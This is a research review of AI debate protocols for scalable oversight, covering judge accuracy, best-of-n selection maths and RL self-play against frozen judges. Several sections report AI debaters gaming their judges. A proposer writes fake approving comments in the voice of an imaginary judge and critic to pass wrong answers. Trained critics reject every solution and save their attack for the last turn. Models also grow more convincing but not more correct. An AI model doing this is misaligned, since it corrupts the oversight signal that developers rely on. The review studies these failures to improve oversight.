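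The debaters in the main experiment wrote four versions of each turn, and Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the most persuasive one for the judge to see. Dropping this selection didn't substantially lower judge accuracy. In a separate tournament with opening arguments only, selection raised Gemini Pro 1.5's Elo rating without a significant gain in accuracy. Stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when the article was hidden, but on the other text tasks the debaters barely differed. Kenton and colleagues had used selection as a stand-in for training, so they call the lack of a clear accuracy gain from selection a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

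The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often even though the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The errors on TruthfulQA were more varied, and half of them involved ambiguous questions.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied this problem two years later with newer models and harder tasks. They used competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, graded automatically by hidden tests, and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. In their proposer-critic debates, the judge never saw the hidden tests or the correct grid. Within each pairing, the proposer's answer stayed the same under every format, so a change in score came from the discussion that followed.

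Their metric needs a little arithmetic. For each class of answer, correct or incorrect,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the answers the judge rightly put in the class, FP those it wrongly put there and FN those it wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that always agrees with a proposer who is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 60.8%, but it never recognises an incorrect answer, so its macro-F1 is only 37.8 out of 100.

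The table gives macro-F1 in points. The critics' scores are calculated from the error rates that Elasky and colleagues report. The critic-judge gap is the critic's score minus the judge's score when the judge is given only the proposer's answer.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Critic | Judge, answer only | Critic-judge gap | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 85.6 | 66.1 | +19.5 | +14.0 |
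| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 89.8 | 71.9 | +17.9 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 74.1 | 62.1 | +12.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 73.1 | 79.2 | −6.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 73.5 | 72.9 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. Elasky and colleagues treat the larger Qwen pair's smaller gain under the simpler judge prompt, 7.3 points, as the sounder estimate. Little of the gains comes from judges dividing their verdicts more evenly, which can raise macro-F1 by itself. For the larger Qwen pair, judges that guessed at random but agreed with the proposer as often as the real judges did would have scored 49.8 under debate and 48.7 under consultancy. In plain accuracy, the first three gains were between 7.6 and 10.9 points.

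Elasky and colleagues say that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Every stronger model in the study was better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose critics didn't help, so that advantage alone doesn't satisfy the first condition.

One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. The larger Qwen judge, reading only the answer, went through the sample inputs and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the same judge found the fault by working through a three-node case that neither debater had run.

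The gpt-oss judge handled another problem differently. The correct output for an input of zero was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The critic told the judge that the program failed on zero. The judge wrote out a table of checks, wrongly stated that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

To see how common this was, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. Among correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of consultancies and 31% of debates, while the judges that benefited from debate had checked in at least 88% of both. This is unusually direct evidence that one set of frozen weights can behave differently when the format changes. However, the labels come from a single model that read fewer than 90 transcripts per group, and no human checked them.

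Checking may not explain the gains, though, because a judge could improve just as much by copying a better critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, as we would expect if the judge were copying. Elasky and colleagues later reported that the larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong, and wrote that much of the judging was probably rubber-stamping. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. Copying would still be worrying, because it works only while the critic is honest, and nobody in this experiment had any incentive to mislead the judge.

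Five pairings are also very few to base a general rule on. Both conditions failed together in the same two pairings, so the data can't show whether either one matters without the other. Among the three pairings where debate helped, the Opus pair has the smallest gap and the largest gain, so the size of the gap doesn't predict the size of the gain. The ARC-AGI-2 results come from about 120 puzzles and have confidence intervals roughly 16 to 20 points wide. The two null results rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. Each judge came from the same developer as its critic, so the two may share blind spots that a judge from another developer wouldn't have.

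Gemini Pro 1.5's debates didn't help Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge, Gemma 7B, at all, even though Gemini Pro 1.5 was far more capable. This suggests that a large capability gap can exist without the judge being able to make use of it, but nobody measured how often Gemma 7B checked the debaters' claims.

### One judge gives a result about one pairing

To isolate the judge's effect, Elasky and colleagues also gave the larger Qwen pair's same transcripts to a stronger judge. They tried each judge with both prompts.

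| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The debate scores stay within 1.4 points of each other, while the consultancy scores vary by almost 13. The gain from debate shrinks because the judge needs less help, and is no longer significant in the last row. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer and build its own test case, which seems to have made the smaller judge reject too many good answers when it had no critic to read. But the simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores under every format, partly because that judge began to return verdicts the software couldn't read.

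Besides the reversal between debate and double consultancy, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports one between debate and the protocol it proposes. In that protocol, two models that disagree look for the claim their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models throughout, the protocol beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges, but debate beat it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups of judges.

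The likely reason is that the collaborative protocol leaves the judge little to decide. The two models almost always ended in agreement, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer in 363 of 365 cases. The score therefore depends mainly on the models, whereas a debate always leaves the judge a dispute to settle. A weak judge does better with the collaborative protocol as long as both models are honest, which the paper assumes.

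The effect of debate depends on the task as well as the pairing. Elasky and colleagues also tested competition mathematics. The gpt-oss pair had gained nothing from debate on code, but on mathematics it scored 74.6 with debate and 68.2 with consultancy. The judge scored 75.0 when it read the proposer's answer without any discussion, so debate's advantage over consultancy came from avoiding the harm done by the consultant's speeches.

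A benchmark that uses a single frozen judge should therefore present its ranking as a result about that judge, those debaters and that task. Running judges of different strengths over the same saved transcripts can show how far the ranking extends. For debate, this takes little extra compute, since most of the compute usually goes to generating the debaters' speeches. Consultancy with an active judge needs new conversations for each judge, because the judge's questions change what the consultant says.

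The other way is to measure the critic-judge gap before comparing protocols. The experimenter has the critic and the judge separately classify a sample of proposed answers, then scores both against the known results. If the critic has no advantage, a null result for debate is weak evidence about debate with a better critic. If the critic has an advantage and the judge's verdicts still don't improve, the transcripts will show whether the judge ever tested the critic's claims. In a debate with assigned sides, neither debater gives its own verdict, so the nearest substitute is to have the debater model answer the questions directly and compare its accuracy with the judge's.

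## Debaters optimised at inference time

A judge may look accurate only because the debaters did little to mislead it. An experimenter can give the judge a harder test by making a debater more persuasive without changing its weights. This is possible even when the debater is a commercial model that only its developer can train.

### Prompting, selection and revision

The simplest method is to improve the debater's instructions. Khan and colleagues adjusted their prompts to raise the win rate, which is how often the judge picks a debater's answer, averaged over debates in which the debater argues each side. They advise against tuning debaters for judge accuracy because models trained to be honest sometimes concede when assigned a false answer, which makes the judge's task trivial and inflates its accuracy. A small change to the wording of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on another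 3% of the questions.

Khan and colleagues applied best-of-N to each turn of a debate, using a language model as the scorer. Like the judge, the scorer had no access to the source text. Because the two debaters wrote simultaneously, each candidate argument was paired with a stock reply in which the opponent merely insisted on being right. A candidate's score was the log probability that the scorer then gave to the debater's side. In one example, two candidates received probabilities of more than 0.999 and about 0.95, and the debater used the first.

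In critique-and-refinement, a critic model that has read the source text writes several critiques of the debater's argument, a scorer picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument in response. This made debaters more persuasive than prompting alone did, but best-of-N did better for the same number of model calls. Critique-and-refinement also produced more concessions, because a critic can ask for evidence that a false answer doesn't have.

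The scorer is also a condition of the experiment, and the label "best-of-16" doesn't specify it. For their main results with model judges, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as both scorer and judge. When they selected arguments with GPT-4-Base instead, the GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate, and its accuracy rose less clearly with the debaters' skill. The two models rank arguments differently, and GPT-4-Base also had a strong bias towards answers in a particular position.

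If the same model is both scorer and judge, selection favours arguments that convince the judge, including those that exploit its errors. If the scorer is a different model, the selected arguments mainly exploit errors that the scorer and judge share. Human judges nearly always see arguments selected by a separate scorer. So did three of the four judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, which used Gemini Pro 1.5 to select arguments for all four. A benchmark with a separate scorer may underestimate how badly a debater could mislead the judge by optimising against it directly.

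### The arithmetic of best-of-n

An experimenter can work out the effect of selection exactly from a pool of outputs. Suppose the pool for one question holds N outputs, ranked by score from 1 (the lowest) to N (the highest), with no ties. The experimenter draws n of them at random, putting each back before the next draw, and keeps the highest-ranked. The kept output has rank r or lower only if every draw does, which happens with probability (r/N)^n. Subtracting the probability that every draw ranks below r leaves the probability of keeping the output of rank r:

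P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n

In an invented pool of four programs, only the top-scored one is wrong. With n = 1, each program has a 1/4 probability of being selected, so accuracy is 75%. With n = 2, the probabilities from lowest rank to highest are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. The probabilities for the three correct programs add up to 9/16, so accuracy falls to 56.25%. If the wrong program had the lowest score instead, the same selection would have raised accuracy.

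| Draws (n) | Accuracy if the wrong program ranks highest | Accuracy if the wrong program ranks lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.5625 | 0.9375 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.056 | over 0.999 |

A judge that accepted all four programs would be right about three of them in either case, so its accuracy on randomly drawn programs doesn't show which column applies.

Researchers usually describe the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the original model's outputs. For each output, one takes the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made it, then averages over the outputs that selection produces. The standard formula, using natural logarithms, is

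KL = log n − (n−1)/n

This formula gives about 0.19 for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it as an exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to include a repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 16 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005.

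The formula overstates the divergence when there are few possible outputs. If a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, selection can at most double the probability of one answer, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The formula's value grows without limit as n increases. In the pool of four programs, the true divergence at n = 2 is 0.174, but the formula gives 0.193.

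The formula suits most debates because long arguments rarely repeat word for word, but it covers only one selection. A debater that gets best-of-16 in each of three rounds can move up to three times as far, or about 5.5. Two experiments can therefore use the same n but apply quite different amounts of optimisation.

### Persuasive debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters make a judge more accurate. They used QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, whose median length was roughly 7,000 tokens (word fragments). To find difficult but fair questions, they kept only those answered correctly by every reader with unlimited time and by fewer than half of the hurried readers. Each question came with its correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judge could see which of their quotations matched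 it.

In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 argued every side, in consultancy as well as debate.

| Condition | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered much of the missing information. The human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the final test.

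To see what persuasiveness contributed, the researchers built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of best-of-N and critique-and-refinement, and ran a tournament. They converted the win rates into Elo ratings, using Claude 2.1 without any selection as the zero baseline. A debater rated E points above its opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−E/400)). GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 averaged 141 across the model judges, so it should beat that baseline about 69% of the time.

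Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. The underlying model affected a debater's rating more than any other factor, so the trend might reflect better models rather than best-of-N selection. But accuracy still rose with win rate among only Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo debaters with different amounts of best-of-N.

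In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as selection made consultants more persuasive, because those arguing for wrong answers improved more. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left less room for selection to improve them. In this experiment, raising n widens debate's lead over consultancy even though the questions, models and judge stay the same, so a comparison between the two protocols also depends on n.

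The evidence that selection helps is weaker for human judges. People were less accurate when the debaters were Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 or GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 than when they were GPT-4-Turbo, but the change of model could explain the difference. Human accuracy was also very similar for the two weaker debaters, although model judges had rated them 79 and −60. Across the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, human accuracy in debates without live questions stayed between 86% and 92%, and one of those experiments used no selection. Each experiment used different questions, so comparing them can't show whether selection helps human judges.

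Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the correct debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them. Often the story contained a decisive passage that the debater never used. Selecting among 16 candidates can't fix this if none of them quotes the passage, and a scorer without access to the story can't detect the omission.

The result also seems to depend on the hidden story. In earlier trials without hidden text, the same researchers had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks. On nine of them, it did worse than a single model answering directly, and debates by GPT-4 didn't help a Claude 2 judge. Kenton and colleagues, whose tasks mostly had no hidden text, found no clear benefit from selecting persuasive arguments. The claim that persuasion leads to truth therefore rests mainly on tasks where the debaters can show the judge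 verified evidence that it lacks.

### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

Arcadia Alignment studied a question closer to training. It asked whether a proposer's solutions are more often correct when it keeps the ones that win debates, and therefore measured proposer accuracy.

For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. A judge was asked whether the solution in each exchange was correct, and the exchange's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes" as opposed to "no". Selection then works backwards from the last turn. Without rebuttals, the best-of-n rule is first applied to the critiques with the ranking reversed, so the critiques that lower a solution's score most get more weight. Each solution's score is the weighted average of its judge scores. The same rule, with the usual ranking, then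 selects among the solutions. Rebuttals add a similar weighting step before the one for critiques.

An invented example shows what selecting between critiques is meant to achieve. Suppose a wrong program gets judge scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under three critiques, because only one critique finds the bug, and a correct program gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The wrong program has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.57. If the critic draws two critiques and uses the more damaging one, the average falls to 0.46 for the wrong program and 0.54 for the correct one, so the proposer does better with the correct program.

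This method can separate the effects of optimising each player, which would be hard in a training run, but it is expensive. The full set of exchanges takes about 52,500 debater calls per question. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, those calls cost roughly $500, plus about $3 for judging with the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. At that rate, the study's 28 questions would cost about $14,000 for one debater model, and each further turn multiplies the number of calls.

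The questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles). The researchers chose questions on which Sonnet succeeded in more than 5% and at most 60% of eight attempts, so that selection could help. They also tried two other debater models and two other judges.

Without a critic, selecting solutions by the judge's score led to judge hacking on LiveCodeBench, where the proposer's win rate rose while its accuracy fell. On ARC-AGI-1, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary prompted critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 but lowered it on Lean.

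More turns also mean more text, so the researchers gave a proposer without a critic as many thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles. On Lean theorem proving, the extra thinking helped more than debate did, so someone who tested only theorem proving could have concluded that the critic wasted tokens.

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened verdicts, and that most of debate's benefit came from the critic's opening position. The results may differ because Elasky and colleagues counted correct verdicts, whereas Arcadia Alignment used the judge's scores to rank 50 solutions to the same problem. A rebuttal can improve that ranking by changing the scores slightly, even if few verdicts switch from "yes" to "no".

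### When a stronger critic makes no difference

Optimising the critic as well as the proposer did not significantly change proposer accuracy overall. Prompted critics and rebuttals did about as well as selected ones. This result broadly held across the debaters and judges, and on another 30 questions that the researchers chose more randomly.

However, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. With a pool of 50 and n = 20, the highest-scoring output receives about a third of the weight, so the estimate depends heavily on a few outputs. On some tasks, the prompted critic had already raised accuracy close to the maximum, so a stronger critic had little room to improve it. Sonnet also wrote its critiques without private reasoning, and it sometimes raised several mistaken objections before reaching a real flaw. By then, the judge had reason to distrust it.

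The comparison also gives the unselected critic an advantage, because its score for a solution is the average over 50 critiques, whereas an ordinary debate contains one. A follow-up analysis posted beneath Arcadia Alignment's study found that averaging over more critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging one added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. The null result therefore means that an adversarial critic adds little to a large sample of ordinary critiques, not that one ordinary critique is enough.

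Selecting the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench programming problems, where better critiques contained a numerical counterexample. It hurt on one problem, where even the selected critiques contained no counterexample.

One of the helpful cases, which is less reassuring than it looks, asks for the expected number of steps a random walk on a tree takes to visit every node. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the sample case. In a weak critique, the critic tested several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula matched them all, which left the judge's score at 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic used a tree with two branches of length one and said that the correct answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, which brought the score down to zero.

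The formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to reach the first end and one to return, then needs three more on average to reach the other end. The judge reached the right verdict from a counterexample with an arithmetic error. The critique was selected for convincing the judge, and a critique with a similar error might have convinced it just as well that a correct program was wrong.

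### Whether selection can stand in for training

Arcadia Alignment argues that best-of-N selection shows which way training would push a model, using a fraction of the compute. The researchers point out that selection changed win rates by more than 20 percentage points, far more than one RL update would, and produced judge hacking even at n = 10. They rely on Gao and colleagues for the claim that the effects of selection indicate those of training.

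Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a model optimises for an imperfect reward. A large reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the "gold" score. Smaller reward models, trained on its preferences, supplied a proxy score. The researchers then optimised a language model's responses against the proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and RL in others, and checked the gold score as they went. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

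best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. In both cases the gold score rises at first and then falls, although the proxy score keeps improving. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β). The researchers fitted this formula on values of n up to 1,000 and then used it to predict the results up to 60,000 successfully.

For the same improvement, RL moved the model much further from its starting point in KL divergence than best-of-n did. KL divergence therefore can't be used to work out how much training best-of-10 is equivalent to. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. RL began with a larger gap between the two scores and later reached a higher gold peak. For debate, this suggests comparing best-of-n and RL at the same win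 rate rather than at the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods such as DPO, which need no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes a different law that fits both best-of-N and policy tilting, a method that shifts probability towards highly rewarded outputs. These results make it more plausible that selection and training follow the same general pattern, in which performance improves and then declines. However, none of this work involves an opponent, and Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the correspondence between selection and training is less straightforward with two players.

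Rare outputs are the main difficulty. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable. If one solution in a thousand contains a trick such as the invented referee, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in a thousand, however highly the judge scores it. RL has no such limit. With a penalty on divergence, its theoretical optimum multiplies each output's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is now the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the trick earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and β is 0.05, the trick becomes about 485 million times more likely relative to everything else, so the optimised model would use it almost every time.

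Actual training may never reach that optimum, especially if the model produces the trick too rarely to be rewarded for it. But training can get there in stages. For instance, a critic might learn to test small cases before it learns to choose revealing ones. Best-of-N can't progress this way because it always samples from the original model.

Selection also carries nothing from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limitation because RL may favour ways of hacking the judge that work on any question. If a phrase slightly raised the judge's score on every problem, training could reinforce it until the model used it everywhere. A search over strategies might find some of these hacks, since a strategy, unlike a selected argument, can be tried again on another question. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses an evolutionary search to find persuasive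 debate strategies for QuALITY questions. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, which theirs weren't.

These objections don't weaken all of the best-of-N results equally. If ten draws are enough to find solutions that fool a judge, those solutions are common enough for RL to find and reward, so the judge hacking on LiveCodeBench is a serious warning about training without a critic. A protocol that holds up under best-of-10 has passed a much weaker test, because that test doesn't expose tricks that are rare or learned gradually. The null result for critics is an even weaker guide to training, since a critic might learn the skill whose absence made selection useless. The finding that further turns can help has some support from training. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal partly made up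 for a weaker judge under RL.

Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its measure with full training runs. A useful version of this comparison would keep the judge, questions and starting model the same, and compare proposer accuracy whenever the trained and selected proposers reach the same win rate. Reading the winning solutions at those points would also show whether training had found arguments missing from the original pool of 50.

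## Debaters trained by self-play against a fixed judge

Reinforcement learning can lead a debater to arguments outside the samples that best-of-N selects from. Irving and colleagues had this kind of training in mind, with two agents improving by debating each other for a judge's verdict. In the debate experiments below, the judge is an off-the-shelf language model with frozen weights, whereas Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge first.

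### One training step

In their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both proposer and critic under different prompts. A training step goes like this:

1. The model, prompted as proposer, reasons privately about a mathematics problem and then writes a solution for the judge to read.
2. The model, prompted as critic, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
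3. In the longer version, the proposer writes a rebuttal.
4. The frozen judge reads the exchange and decides whether the original answer is correct. It does this eight times, and the proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour. The critic's reward is 1 − r.
5. The training algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely and responses with lower rewards less likely. Updates from both roles change the same weights.

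If six of the eight votes favour the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, whatever the correct answer is. The effect of a reward on training depends on how it compares with the rewards for other responses to the same problem. To get these responses, Kenton and colleagues choose one turn at random, keep the turns before it, and sample several alternatives for that turn. For example, if four critiques of one solution receive 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a standard algorithm would subtract the average, 0.375, making the last two critiques more likely and the first two less likely.

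Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, but they held eight separate debates on each question and compared the eight critics' rewards. Each critic faced a different solution, so it could earn an above-average reward just because its solution was bad. This adds noise to the critic's training, which Kenton and colleagues avoid by having the critics share the same solution.

Kenton and colleagues would use only the proposer's first response after training, so they mostly don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its critiques lead to rewards that train the proposer to be correct.

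### What happens to a frozen judge

A frozen judge's accuracy can fall as training changes the arguments it reads. To see how this affects the reward, let a be the share of solutions that are correct, t the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The judge's overall acceptance rate is

a·t + (1 − a)·f

Both t and f can change even when the judge is frozen, because they depend on what the solutions look like. A proposer can raise its reward by solving more problems, which raises a, or by making its wrong solutions more convincing, which raises f.

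*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a setting without an opponent. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems with its reasoning suppressed, judged its own answers, and was trained with DPO to prefer those it had accepted. Before training, it answered 20.9% of the problems correctly and accepted 71.6% of its answers, including about 96% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones. After training, it accepted 93.8% of its answers but answered only 20.2% of the problems correctly.

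Zhou then gave the trained models' wrong answers to the original judges, whose weights had not changed. On a sample of 128 questions, the 4B judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 89%. The 8B judge's rose from 44% to 93%, so the judge that had accepted the fewest wrong answers before training accepted the most afterward. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the judge's reward, rather than DPO in general, widened the gap.

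The effect was much smaller when the model could reason step by step. In that setting, 83.6% of its answers were correct before training, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was 8.6 percentage points. That gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a judge may seem robust on an easy task only because the model makes few mistakes.

This kind of drift may not be inevitable. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen scorer as the reward for mathematical reasoning and found no significant change over 310 steps in how well the scorer ranked correct solutions above wrong ones. But in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), a different kind of language model trained on the arithmetic game Game24 learned to exploit every frozen scorer within a few hundred updates, unless the researchers kept retraining the scorer on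 the model's latest outputs. Neither experiment involved a debate, and the models differ too much to show which feature protected the scorer in the first experiment. Experimenters therefore have to keep checking the judge during training.

Adding an opponent creates a second source of drift, because the proposer benefits when the judge accepts more wrong solutions and the critic benefits when the judge rejects more correct ones. Debate can therefore reduce one of these errors while increasing the other.

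### Better solutions from worse verdicts

Wells and colleagues found that the critic won this contest. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct on difficult competition problems from the MATH dataset. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model that the debaters started from. In one format, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In another, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then replied again.

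For comparison, one proposer was trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another on the true answers. Training on the true answers, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives an approximate ceiling for how well a proposer could do when trained on a judge's reward.

Proposer accuracy on held-out questions rose in every run. With the Llama judge, accuracy in both debate formats ended between that of the run without a critic and that of RLVR. With the Qwen judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge already classified solutions almost perfectly at the start of training.

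In the longer debates, the Llama judge's verdicts became far less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened to the Qwen judge, but more slowly. In the transcripts, the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, for instance by insisting that it did not meet the standard of a complete proof. In the longer debates, the critic also learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

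It may seem odd that such a judge could train a better proposer. The reason is probably that the algorithm compares solutions with one another, so the proposer can learn from a small difference between two low acceptance rates. The figures in this example are invented, with equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions:

| | Before the critic learns | After the critic learns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 80% | 10% |
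| Wrong solutions accepted | 30% | 2% |
| Accuracy of the verdicts | 75% | 54% |
| Average reward for being correct, minus reward for being wrong | 0.50 | 0.08 |

A correct solution still earns more on average, so the updates push the proposer in the right direction, though the signal is weaker and therefore noisier. If the critic got the judge to reject every solution, they would all earn the same reward and the proposer would stop learning.

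If a developer will use only the proposer's solutions, rising accuracy matters more than the critic's honesty. But the developer can measure accuracy only because MATH has known answers, and the remaining difference in rewards may not last through a longer run. Wells and colleagues suggest that the judge hacking may be their most important finding. They blame the rules of the game, which reward the critic for every rejection and give it the last word. Penalizing critiques that the proposer shows to be spurious might help, as might making the final statements simultaneous.

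The plots come from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues also put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the run without a critic, and had no run with an untrained critic, so the comparison can't show whether training the critic helped. Each generation was limited to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to weaken a model that had already largely mastered the dataset. If so, some of the improvement may have come from learning to fit solutions within the limit.

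Training a model of this size is cheap. Wells and colleagues estimated the cost of 100 steps of 512 debates each at about $250, half of what Arcadia Alignment paid to sample debates on a single question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N saves money only when the model is expensive to train or can't be trained.

### A critic that kept the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues chose harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, so that their model had plenty to learn. The debaters started from a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge got about 66% of the problems right when it solved them itself. The proposer started slightly below this accuracy and soon passed it, so the judge became the weaker model only after training began.

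They used the true answers to follow both the proposer's accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. The MCC is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the invented example above, it falls from 0.50 to 0.17. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking, whichever kind of error causes it.

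Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to approve its own solution by writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

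In one late solution, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would be waiting right after lunch and answered 128, then added several lines in which an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge agreed. The real judge accepted the solution. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive at any point in the afternoon or might already have been typed.

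With a trained critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The peak was also higher:

| Source of the training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 0.726 |
| Judge with a critic | 0.747 |
| True answers (RLVR) | 0.773 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between judge rewards and true answers, calculated from the unrounded figures as (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263).

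Some critiques worked as hoped. In one algebra problem, the proposer found a minimum of about 15.86 from a bound that no valid set of numbers reaches. The critic explained in a few sentences that the proposer's equation had only one real root at that point, but the problem required three. The critic was right (the true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97), and the judge rejected the solution.

The 45% figure is uncertain because it comes from a difference of two percentage points and its denominator depends on a single RLVR run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered 37%. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high under debate. Without true answers, a developer wouldn't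 know when to stop the run that had no critic.

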